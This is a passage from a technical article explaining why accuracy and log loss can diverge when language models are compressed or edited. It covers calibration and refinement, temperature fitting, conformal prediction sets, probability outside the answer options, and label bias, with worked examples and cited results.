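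The main example also works in reverse. If the original model is 80% accurate with a confidence of 0.95 and the compressed one is 70% accurate with a confidence of 0.70, accuracy falls by ten points while the loss improves from 0.640 to 0.611. Someone who checked only the loss would conclude that compression had helped. The loss improves because the compressed model, although it makes 50% more mistakes, gives its wrong answers a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.95.

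### The critical accuracy

How accurate must a more confident model be to match the old loss? Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, derive a formula for this critical accuracy. If the original model has accuracy $a$ and confidence $c$, its loss is

$$L = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Writing the same expression for a new accuracy $a'$ and a new confidence $c'$, setting it equal to $L$ and solving for $a'$ gives

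$$a' = \frac{-\ln(1-c') - L}{\ln c' - \ln(1-c')}$$

The numerator is the loss on a wrong answer at the new confidence minus the old average loss. The denominator is the loss on a wrong answer minus the loss on a right one, both at the new confidence. In the main example, the ratio is $(2.996 - 0.611)/(2.996 - 0.051)$, or 0.810. The compressed model's accuracy is 80%, one percentage point below the 81.0% required to match the old average loss.

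Starting from the same original model, 70% accurate with a confidence of 0.70, the requirement rises quickly:

| New confidence | Accuracy needed to match the old loss |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 72.0% |
| 0.90 | 77.0% |
| 0.95 | 81.0% |
| 0.99 | 86.9% |
| 0.999 | 91.2% |

Veličković and colleagues plot such values as "iso-perplexity curves", along which accuracy and confidence change but perplexity doesn't. A model below the curve has a higher loss than the original, even if it is more accurate. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100%, because a single mistake made with complete confidence has an infinite loss.

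The curves can also slope downwards. A model that is 90% accurate with a confidence of 0.60 has a loss of 0.551. If its confidence rises to 0.80, its accuracy can fall to 77% and the loss will still improve slightly, to 0.542. The loss can therefore improve while accuracy falls if an overconfident model becomes less confident or an underconfident model becomes more confident.

The formula assumes two options and the same confidence on every question, whether the answer is right or wrong. A real model's confidence varies from question to question, which can change the loss substantially. Suppose the 80% accurate model has a confidence of 0.95 when it is right but only 0.55 when it is wrong. Its loss is 0.201, which is lower than any uniform confidence could achieve at that accuracy. The number of options also matters. If a wrong answer gets 0.95 and three other options split the rest equally,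 the correct one gets 0.017, and the loss on that question is 4.09 nats instead of the 3.00 it would be with two options. The formula shows that a divergence is possible, but predicting one in a particular model requires that model's probabilities on each question.

### The parity experiment

For this reason, Veličković and colleagues looked for the effect in a trained model by comparing loss and score directly instead of using the curves. They used the parity task, in which a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and predicts whether the number of 1s is odd. The rule is simple, but transformers have difficulty applying it to strings longer than those they trained on.

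They trained a small transformer for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 steps. They tested each copy on new strings of the training lengths and on 128-bit strings. The score was micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every input has exactly one label.

On the training lengths, the correlation between loss and score was −0.94, so copies with a lower loss nearly always scored higher. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive. The copy with the best score on these strings had one of the worst losses, so someone choosing by loss would have rejected it. It was also among the most confident copies.

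The experiment shows that a familiar link between loss and accuracy can disappear when the test differs from the training data. But it used one small model on one artificial task, and the copies came from successive stages of training, not from compression. If most copies did little better than guessing on 128 bits, differences in confidence would account for most of the variation in loss, and the sign of the correlation would be weak evidence about models that can do the task.

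### The same divergence in larger models

The effect is older than language models. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. If the correctly classified images had contributed no loss, the average loss on a misclassified image would have been 4.2 nats at pass 50 and 13.3 at pass 4,000.

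Soudry and colleagues explain how held-out loss can rise while accuracy improves, using a proof for simpler, linear classifiers. Once such a classifier gets every training example right, it can still lower its training loss by scaling up its weights, which makes all its predictions more confident. The boundary between the classes also improves slowly, so the classifier makes fewer mistakes on new data. But the loss on the remaining mistakes keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the training time. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using the error rate rather than held-out loss to decide when to stop training. That advice suits only people who don't rely on the probabilities.

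Fine-tuning had the same effect on language models in three of the six benchmarks that Samplawski and colleagues report:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (working out what a sentence refers to) | 51.1% → 76.0% | 1.656 → 2.614 |
| SLAKE (questions about medical images) | 78.9% → 89.2% | 0.778 → 0.980 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 50.2% → 51.3% | 1.749 → 4.757 |

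On MathVerse, accuracy rose by about one point while the loss nearly tripled. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy rose and the loss fell, so fine-tuning doesn't always make accuracy and loss diverge.

Yang and colleagues provide evidence of the opposite divergence in compressed models. They quantized eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits and tested each on nine benchmarks, for 72 combinations, calculating probabilities over the listed options only. With GPTQ, using web text from C4 as the sample data for quantization, accuracy was worse than the original model's in 83.3% of combinations and NLL was worse in 68.1%. That is 60 and 49 combinations, so in at least 11 of the 72, accuracy fell but NLL did not get worse. The same subtraction gives at least nine with Wikipedia text as the sample data. These counts don't show how large the changes were, and some of the changes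 may be noise.

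## What each measure shows about a model's uncertainty

Neither accuracy nor NLL fully describes a model's uncertainty. Accuracy does not measure confidence at all, and NLL depends only on the probability the model gives the correct option, so it does not show how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong ones.

Negative log-likelihood depends only on the probability a model gives the correct option, so it can be the same for an unsure model and a confidently wrong one. If the correct option out of four gets 0.25, the loss is 1.39 nats whether the other three also get 0.25 each or one of them gets 0.75. Averaging the loss over questions also hides how it varies between them. An average of 1.20 nats can come from giving the correct option 0.30 on every question, or from giving it 0.95 on 80% of the questions and 0.003 on the rest.

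NLL doesn't show why a model is unsure. A short biography may contain no clue to the person's gender, so a probability of 0.5 for each of two options may be the best any model can do. A model may also give each option 0.5 because it hasn't learned a fact that is easy to look up. The loss is 0.69 nats in both cases, but a better model could lower it only in the second.

### Entropy, Brier score and calibration error

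Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are, without using the answer key:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy distinguishes a hedge from a confident error. A hedge that gives four options equal probability has an entropy of 1.39 nats, while a confident error that puts 0.75 on a wrong option and 0.25 on the correct one has 0.56. Unlike entropy, the Brier score uses the answer key. It sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and the hedge scores 0.75 while the confident error scores 1.13. The Brier score for a single answer is at most 2, whereas the log loss has no upper limit.

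Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and average the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $n$ answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model is right on 80 of 100 answers to which it gave 0.80, that bin contributes nothing.

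The table applies these measures to four invented models. Each answers ten two-option questions and gets eight right.

| Model | Confidence | Entropy | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 on all ten | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 on all ten | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.60 on all ten | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| D | 1.00 on five (all right), 0.60 on five (three right) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0 |

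Model B has by far the lowest entropy, although it is wrong on a fifth of the questions. Low entropy means only that the probabilities are concentrated, whether or not the answers are correct. B and C have almost the same ECE, but B's confidence is too high and C's is too low. B is slightly better than C on the Brier score but far worse on NLL, because the logarithm penalizes B's two mistakes at 0.99 confidence much more heavily. Whether an edit made the probabilities worse can therefore depend on which score is used.

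An ECE of 0 doesn't guarantee useful probabilities either. A and D both have an ECE of 0, but only D's confidence helps a user find the doubtful answers. A model that guesses between two options and always gives each a probability of 0.5 would also have an ECE of 0.

### Splitting the loss into calibration and refinement

The difference between A and D is called refinement. Log loss splits exactly into a calibration part and a refinement part because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities match the actual ones. If an answer is right 70% of the time, stating 0.70 gives an expected loss of 0.611 nats, stating 0.90 gives 0.765 and stating 0.99 gives 1.389. The Brier score is also proper. Accuracy doesn't reward stating the actual probability, because it is 70% for any stated probability above 0.5. Scoring a model by the average probability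 of the correct answer is worse, since stating 1.00 would give the highest score.

Now take all the questions on which a model gives the same probabilities $p$, and let $q_i$ be the share of them on which option $i$ is correct. The average loss in this group is $-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$ gives

$$-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i = \underbrace{\sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big)}_{\text{refinement loss}}$$

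The calibration error is the KL divergence between the actual frequencies and the stated probabilities, and it is zero only when they match. The refinement loss is the entropy of the actual frequencies. Averaging both over all groups gives the split for the whole test. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the refinement loss is also the lowest loss achievable by replacing each set of probabilities the model gives with a better one. For a group with frequencies $q$, the best replacement is $q$ itself, because the log loss is proper.

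If the models in the table are equally reliable whichever option they choose, A, B and C all have a refinement loss of 0.50. B's calibration error adds 0.43 and C's adds 0.09. D has a refinement loss of 0.34 and no calibration error.

Splitting the loss into refinement loss and calibration error explains how accuracy and loss can rise together. In the earlier two-option example, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% while the loss rose from 0.611 to 0.640 nats. The original model was perfectly calibrated, so its whole loss was refinement loss. The compressed model's outputs are more informative, which lowers the refinement loss by 0.111 nats to 0.500, but its excessive confidence adds a calibration error of 0.140 nats, so the total loss is higher.

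Accuracy limits a model's refinement loss but doesn't determine it. With two options, we can always replace the model's probabilities with its accuracy $a$ for the option it chooses and $1-a$ for the other, so its refinement loss is at most the entropy of $a$ and $1-a$. GPT-J reached 97.5% accuracy on Bios Gender after its LASER edit, which gives a limit of 0.12 nats, but its reported loss was 4.20. Most of that gap comes from probability the model assigned to words outside the two options, which changing the temperature may not fix.

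Accuracy can also rise without any gain in refinement. If GPT-J's accuracy on epistemic reasoning rose from 37.1% to 62.9% only because it switched labels, and each version gave every question the same probabilities, its refinement loss would be 0.66 nats both before and after the edit, since neither version would distinguish one question from another.

Berta and colleagues divide refinement loss into two parts. Irreducible loss comes from ambiguous questions, and even the best possible predictor would have it. Grouping loss comes from ignorance, when a model gives the same probabilities to questions that a better predictor would separate. If A and D had answered the same questions, at least 0.16 of A's 0.50 would be grouping loss, because D's loss was only 0.34. Irreducible loss is hard to estimate, but it depends only on the questions, so compression cannot change it. If refinement loss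 rises on a fixed test, the model's outputs have therefore lost information about the answers.

### Fitting a temperature

Temperature fitting is the simplest way to remove calibration error. It divides every logit $z_i$ by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them, but neither changes their order, so accuracy stays the same. The usual procedure is to find the $T$ with the lowest NLL on held-out questions with known answers, then measure NLL on other questions.

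Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this is an easy problem. Written in terms of $\beta = 1/T$, the loss curve is convex, and its slope is

$$\frac{d\,\text{NLL}}{d\beta} = \frac{\text{NLL} - \text{average entropy}}{\beta}$$

At the best temperature, NLL therefore equals the average entropy, as it does for A and D in the table. Model B has an NLL of 0.93 and an entropy of 0.06, so raising its temperature $T$ (lowering $\beta$) reduces its loss. This method fails if the model answers every held-out question correctly, because the loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0. On a small sample, this would make the model far too confident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping $T$ at 1 or above in that case.

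The next table shows one loss increase that disappears after fitting and one that remains. It assumes the held-out and test questions have the same error rates.

| Example | Model | Accuracy | Loss before fitting | Loss after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase disappears | Original | 70% | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| | Compressed | 80% | 0.640 | 0.500 |
| Increase remains | Original | 75% | 0.395 | 0.395 |
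| | Compressed | 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the upper example, repeated from earlier, a temperature of 2.12 lowers the compressed model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.80. Its loss then falls below the original model's, so the increase in loss from compression was entirely due to poor calibration.

In the lower example, the original model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.98, of which 49 are right, and 50 with a confidence of 0.52, of which 26 are right. The compressed model gives all 100 with a confidence of 0.80 and gets 80 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the best temperature for each is 1, which changes nothing. The compressed model makes fewer mistakes, but its confidence no longer separates near-certain answers from near-guesses. Someone who sends doubtful answers to a human for checking might well prefer the original.

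Temperature fitting can also leave some calibration error. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.95 and on 95% of those it gives 0.70, with equal numbers of each. Its loss is 0.667. Perfect relabelling would swap the two confidence levels and reduce the loss to 0.405, but a single temperature can't reverse their order and only reduces it to 0.586. The loss after fitting is therefore an upper estimate of the refinement loss. Berta and colleagues consider this estimate good for neural networks, and they prove that it is exact for a simple two-class model with bell-shaped data.

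Changing the temperature does not affect accuracy when the model chooses from a single list of logits, but it can when answers have several tokens and the temperature applies to each token separately. For example, a one-token answer with a probability of 0.30 is less likely than a two-token answer whose tokens have 0.60 each, for a total of 0.36. If the only alternatives are a token with 0.10 at the first step and one with 0.40 at the second, a temperature of 2 changes the answers' probabilities to 0.33 and 0.26, making the one-token answer more likely. Applying the temperature to the answers' total log-probabilities avoids this.

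A model's NLL can fall while its calibration error, as usually measured, rises. *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes an image classifier that was already fairly well calibrated. A temperature of 0.952 gave the lowest NLL but a higher calibration error than no adjustment at all.

A fair comparison needs a separate temperature for the original and the compressed model, because the original may be miscalibrated too. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point about comparing classifiers, since differences in general over- or underconfidence can hide other trends and temperature fitting removes those differences. The published LASER results can't be compared in this way because they are averages, and fitting a temperature requires the model's probabilities for each question.

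### Rising test loss and falling test error

Guo and colleagues brought this kind of divergence to wide attention in 2017. They trained a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse. They attributed this to the model's growing confidence, an explanation similar to the one Soudry and colleagues gave for linear classifiers.

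They also found that much of the miscalibration was easy to correct. For another 110-layer network on the same images, fitting a single temperature cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters overfitted the held-out images and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

Guo and colleagues concluded that the network had gained accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". Berta and colleagues later made this more precise by tracking both parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement loss, while training an 18-layer classifier. The two parts reached their lowest points at different times, and the total loss was lowest at a compromise that was best for neither. They recommend stopping training when the loss after temperature fitting is lowest, then fitting the temperature once more.

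On three image datasets, this rule gave a lower final loss than stopping by the ordinary loss. Results on tabular data were similar for large datasets but noisy for small ones. Stopping by accuracy, which Soudry and colleagues had preferred to stopping by loss, often left a poor log loss on tabular data even after temperature fitting. Ranking compressed versions of a model by the same rule would avoid the overconfidence that a search by accuracy allows and keep good candidates that a search by raw loss would reject. But Berta and colleagues tested the rule only on training and tuning.

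### Prediction sets for compressed models

*Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) uses a different method, conformal prediction, to measure uncertainty in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It replaces the single answer with a prediction set, a list of options that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, called coverage. The benchmark sets coverage at 90%.

The benchmark uses five multiple-choice tasks with six options per question, two of which are "I don't know" and "None of the above". For each task, it uses 1,000 questions to set a threshold and another 1,000 to test it. One of its two scoring rules gives each threshold question a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the correct option. The threshold is the 901st-lowest score. If it is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A model that gives the six options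 probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 would get a set containing the first two.

The guarantee holds because, if the new question is drawn in the same way as the threshold questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. It therefore falls within the first 901 at least 90% of the time. This coverage rate is an average over questions, so coverage can be lower on hard ones. The other scoring rule adds up probabilities from the most probable option downwards, and the benchmark averages the results of both rules.

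The argument holds for any fixed model, however badly compressed. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) therefore uses average set size as the main comparison, with accuracy as a measure of usefulness and ECE as a diagnostic. A larger average set size means that the model's sets must include more options to reach the same coverage.

Prediction set size is closer to a measure of refinement than of calibration, because the threshold adapts to a model that is generally too confident. With two options and the scoring rule above, changing the temperature doesn't change any prediction set. It can change the sets when there are six options, but larger sets after compression still aren't evidence of overconfidence.

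The table gives accuracy and average set size over the benchmark's five tasks. AWQ rounds only the weights to 4 bits, QuaRot rounds weights and activations to 4 bits, and Wanda removes half the weights.

| Model | Original | AWQ | QuaRot | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.1%, 3.09 | 43.2%, 3.19 | 22.0%, 5.65 | 31.1%, 3.58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.5%, 2.17 | 73.2%, 2.18 | 66.5%, 2.54 | 66.6%, 2.42 |
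| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3%, 2.45 | 67.6%, 2.53 | 45.8%, 3.20 | 43.7%, 2.94 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.4%, 2.68 | 69.6%, 2.68 | 18.3%, 5.46 | 63.4%, 2.83 |

Rounding only the weights to 4 bits changed uncertainty little in most models and hardly at all in Llama 2 70B and Qwen3 8B. Rounding the activations as well did much more harm, especially to the smaller models. On Llama 2 7B, it raised the average set size to 5.65 out of six options, so the sets excluded almost nothing.

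Llama 3.1 8B with AWQ shows a small divergence like LASER's, with accuracy up by 1.3 points and slightly larger sets. A gain this small could be noise, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points per task. The divergence was clearer, and in the opposite direction, when Wanda removed 30% of the same model's weights. Accuracy at choosing the right reply in a dialogue fell from 63.4% to 57.4%, but under one of the scoring rules the average set shrank from 2.80 to 2.59. Coverage stayed at 92.7%, so the smaller sets didn't come from missing more correct answers.

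Accuracy is a particularly poor guide to uncertainty when a model is already guessing. Before compression, Falcon 7B's accuracy was 24.4%, about what random choice among the four ordinary options would give. Removing half its weights, chosen by size alone, left accuracy at 25.2% but raised the average size of its prediction sets from 3.75 to 5.02 options.

Damage can also increase sharply with a little more pruning. On reading comprehension, under the same scoring rule, Llama 3.1 8B had an average set size of 1.13 before pruning, 1.19 with 30% of its weights removed, 1.41 with 40%, and 2.24 with 50%. Testing a compressed model at one setting may therefore not show that slightly more compression would make it much worse.

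Small sets also need a coverage check. After SliceGPT, which removes whole rows and columns of the weight matrices, Qwen3 8B had an average set size of 1.00 but an accuracy of 25.2%. Sets of one option that are right about a quarter of the time are far below 90% coverage, and the benchmark marks this result as unreliable.

### Confidence and calibration after compression

Many models are miscalibrated before compression. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, report that models are typically well calibrated after their initial training but poorly calibrated after training on human preferences. Mattei and Loureiro report that written-out reasoning can also harm calibration. The effect of compression is therefore the difference between the compressed model's calibration and the original model's.

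*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) measured this change for 4-bit GPTQ on six benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the original LLaMA 7B had an average confidence of 95.3% in its wrong answers before quantization and 95.1% afterwards. The average probability of the correct option fell from 56.8% to 53.7%. Calibration error, already 37.8 before quantization, rose by 4.1 points, or about a tenth.

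Calibration error rose in most comparisons, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell by 2.9 points for the smallest BLOOM model and by 3.5 points for the smallest OPT model. On HellaSwag, confidence changed most on examples where the original model had been unsure.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that quantization did little overall damage to calibration. They tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of five models of up to 7 billion parameters on five datasets, using a different quantization method. Calibration often improved slightly in Mistral 7B and stayed the same or got worse in two Qwen models. Calibration can remain stable even when a model's answers get worse, because confidence can fall along with accuracy. In the 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B, accuracy on a test for toxic comments fell by 14% and average confidence fell by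 13%.

Recalibrating a compressed model can help when its accuracy and negative log-likelihood diverge. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier successes in recalibrating quantized models as a sign that the distortion is systematic. A random distortion would be much harder to undo with a simple correction.

Even good average calibration may not show which facts a model has lost. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and asked them short factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They then recalibrated each model on 20% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The recalibration could change the confidence scores but not reverse their order.

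After compression with 4-bit GPTQ, Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to 22.3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame. Its median confidence in these new mistakes was 0.50 for obscure subjects and 0.60 for famous ones. Removing 30% of the weights with Wanda gave almost the same figures. On a second set of questions, the medians under GPTQ were 0.63 to 0.67.

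Wu and colleagues call this overconfidence, but confidence on wrong answers alone can't establish that. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 40% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.60, and a study that looks only at wrong answers will find all of those. Comparing the newly lost facts with other questions is more informative. The original Llama model answered only 26% of PopQA correctly, so average confidence after recalibration should be about 0.26 or less. Confidence on the newly lost facts is roughly twice that, so a user who filtered out low-confidence answers would let many of these errors through.

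ECE did not reveal this. Compressed models had lower ECE, which indicates better calibration, than the originals in 100 of the 105 combinations of model and compression setting on PopQA. Some of the largest improvements came from models that had stopped working, because ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy and is low when both are near zero. With 2-bit GPTQ, for example, Llama lost 97.3% of its correct answers and its accuracy fell to about 1%, while its median confidence in the lost facts about obscure subjects fell to 0.03.

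## Probability outside and between the answer options

In the calculations so far, the listed options shared all the probability. But a language model also gives some probability to every other word in its vocabulary, and compression can change how much. Accuracy and loss can therefore diverge even on a single question with two options.

### Splitting the loss in two

Let $p_c$ be the probability of the correct option out of everything the model could say next. Let $M$ be the option mass, the total probability of all the listed options. The option-normalised probability of the correct option is $q_c = p_c / M$. Since $p_c = M q_c$, taking logarithms gives

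$$-\ln p_c = -\ln M - \ln q_c$$

The first term is the loss from putting probability outside the options. The second, the option-normalised loss, is the loss from giving some of the remaining probability to incorrect options. In the planet example, the option mass was 0.60 and the correct option's share of it was 0.50, so the first term is 0.51 nats and the second is 0.69 nats, for a total loss of 1.20 nats.

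Classification accuracy ignores the first term. It depends only on which option is the most probable, and dividing every option by the same $M$ doesn't change their order. Here is an invented two-option question before and after an edit to the model:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Option mass | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Correct option's share of it | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Cost of probability outside the options | 3.22 | 3.91 |
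| Option-normalised loss | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| **Full loss (nats)** | **3.95** | **4.20** |
| Answer | Wrong | Right |

The edit improves the choice between the options, which saves 0.45 nats, but it also halves the option mass, which costs 0.69.

The split also holds for averages over a test, as long as we average the logarithms and not the option masses. If the option mass is 0.5 on one question and 0.005 on another, the average first term is 3.00 nats. The negative logarithm of the average option mass is only 1.38 nats.

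### GPT-J's answers about gender

LASER's largest accuracy gain, for GPT-J on Bios Gender, looks like this example. The loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20 nats, whereas a model that split all its probability evenly between the two options would have a loss of only 0.69. Sharma and colleagues end each prompt with "The person is" and compare the probabilities of "male" and "female". A model could easily continue with "a" instead, so it would not be surprising if the two options together received little probability.

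A few extremely confident mistakes could also produce a high average loss, but this explanation is far-fetched for the edited model. If "male" and "female" had shared all the probability, the loss on each right answer would have been at most 0.69 nats. The average loss on the 2.5% of answers that were wrong would then have been at least 141 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-61}$ for the correct word. The explanation is unlikely but possible for the original model, which was wrong 29.1% of the time. The same calculation gives 11.6 nats, or a probability of about one in 100,000.

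The published averages are therefore consistent with low option mass, but they don't establish that it was low in both versions or that a further fall caused the rise in loss. Checking this would require recording the probabilities of both words on every question, before and after the edit, and averaging the two loss terms separately. If the option-normalised loss fell while the option-mass term rose, the edit improved the choice between the words but made them less likely overall.

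### What determines the option mass

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured option mass in six models of the GPT-3 era. On MMLU, they separated the effect of showing a model the answer options from that of showing it the question. Without worked examples, adding the options raised the average option mass from 0% to 67% but changed accuracy by about six points. Adding the question raised option mass by three points and accuracy by 12. The models mainly learned from the options what form an answer should take, and the question helped them choose one.

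Higher option mass didn't reliably go with higher accuracy. Across different prompts for MMLU, the rank correlation between the two was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, but −0.84 for curie, a GPT-3 model trained only to predict the next token.

The test format limits how much this mechanism can matter. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options with letters, asked for a letter and included one worked example, option mass was close to 100% in all six models, so the first term of the loss was close to zero. Compression can still increase this term if it makes a model worse at following the format. Before compression, the term is more likely to be large with prompts like the one for Bios Gender, which asks for a word and has no worked example.

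### Different wordings of the same answer

Some of the probability outside the options may belong to correct answers that are worded differently. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) use a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "Whirlpool bath", but "Bathtub" is also a good answer and much more common. Any probability that a model gives to "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath".

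This competition can raise the loss even when a model gives the right idea more probability. Suppose the original model gives 0.05 to the correct option, "Whirlpool bath", 0.06 to the wrong option, "Puddle", and 0.40 to "Bathtub", which is not an option. The compressed model gives them 0.03, 0.02 and 0.45. The answer changes from wrong to right, and the total probability of the two bath phrases rises from 0.45 to 0.48. But the loss on "Whirlpool bath" rises from 3.00 to 3.51 nats.

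The effect on the loss can be large. In one of Holtzman and colleagues' examples, the task is to explain why a bar closed. GPT-3 assigns a log-probability of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" and about −20 to "it was 3:30 AM". Both are good answers, but the loss is about four nats higher for the second.

Wiegreffe and colleagues give a simple test for whether other wordings could have changed the model's choice. They couldn't have if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options:

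$$1 - M < p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}}$$

If "Whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other answers. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", the total for "Puddle" and its synonyms would be 0.45, still less than 0.55. In the planet example, 0.40 lies outside the options and the gap is only 0.15, so the test can't rule out a different choice.

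Holtzman and colleagues try to correct for competition by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". A rare wording then isn't penalised for being rare. The table shows how the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy depended on the scoring rule:

| Benchmark | Raw probability | Log-probability per token | Relative to a neutral phrase |
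|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Within each row, the model and the probability it gives the correct answer after the question stay the same, but accuracy varies by up to 25 points depending on the scoring rule. Each rule gives the highest accuracy in one row. A paper that scores the original and compressed models with different rules could therefore report a large gain or loss in accuracy that compression did not cause.

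Competition between wordings doesn't fully explain why the correction often helps. Holtzman and colleagues removed the competition on COPA, a test of cause and effect, by reversing the questions. They scored the same words, "the bar closed", after each of two possible reasons, instead of scoring the reasons after "The bar closed because". They conclude that competition was the main cause of the lower scores under the other rules. But accuracy rose in only four of the eight models compared with raw scoring of the original questions. It fell in three, including the largest, and stayed the same in one.

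*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) finds similar problems in three current decision models, which assign probabilities to a supplied list of choices. When several choices are correct, these models concentrate probability on one of them, even when they rank every correct choice above every wrong one. They also give different probabilities to identical copies of a correct choice. A correct choice may therefore have a low probability only because another correct choice received more.

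### How length changes the choice

Holtzman and colleagues suggest two reasons why dividing an answer's log-probability by its length often helps. A model may assign a little probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, which lowers the total probability of long answers more than short ones. Length may also roughly track how improbable an answer is without the question, so dividing by it partly corrects for rare wordings.

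The choice between total and per-token scores matters for compression because adding the same loss to every token can change which option the model chooses. Suppose the correct option is one token with a negative log-likelihood of 2.0 nats, while a wrong option has three tokens at 0.6 nats each, for a total of 1.8. The original model chooses the wrong option because its total is lower. If compression adds 0.5 nats to every token, the totals become 2.5 and 3.3, so the compressed model chooses the correct option and accuracy improves even though every token has become less probable.

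Per-token scores would select the wrong option both before compression (0.6 against 2.0) and after it (1.1 against 2.5). Under total scores, the same damage would turn a right answer into a wrong one if the long option were correct. Uniform damage therefore favours short options under total scores, and its effect on accuracy depends on how often the short option is correct.

Some papers report a loss already divided by length. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), a study of how performance grows with training, divides the correct answer's loss by its length in bytes and ranks options by a probability adjusted for length in characters. Such figures can't be split directly into option mass and option-normalised loss, because the split requires the undivided log-probability of every option.

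### Bias towards one option

An edit can also raise accuracy by removing a general preference for one label. Suppose that a model has to label statements as true or false. Its log-odds for a statement are the logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false", and it answers "true" when they are positive. We can write them as

$$\ln\frac{p_i(\text{true})}{p_i(\text{false})} = s_i + b$$

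where $s_i$ depends on statement $i$ and $b$ is an offset that is the same for every statement. In the next example, half the statements are true, with $s_i = 1$, and half are false, with $s_i = -1$. The original model has an offset of 2, and the edit removes it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of true statements | 3 | 1 |
| Log-odds of false statements | 1 | −1 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 100% |
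| Option-normalised loss | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The edit doubles accuracy without adding information about any statement. The original model already gave true statements higher log-odds than false ones, and only the threshold separating them was wrong. Fitting a temperature wouldn't have improved accuracy, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number can't change their sign.

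The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets higher log-odds than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Adding the same number to all the log-odds doesn't change this area, so an edit that raises accuracy but not the area has probably just moved the dividing line between statements classified as true and false. If the area rises too, the edit has improved the ranking of the statements.

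Removing an offset can raise both accuracy and the full loss if option mass falls at the same time. In the example, removing the offset lowers the option-normalised loss by 0.37 nats. If the option mass also fell from 0.5 to 0.3 on every statement, the full loss would rise from 1.37 to 1.52 nats.

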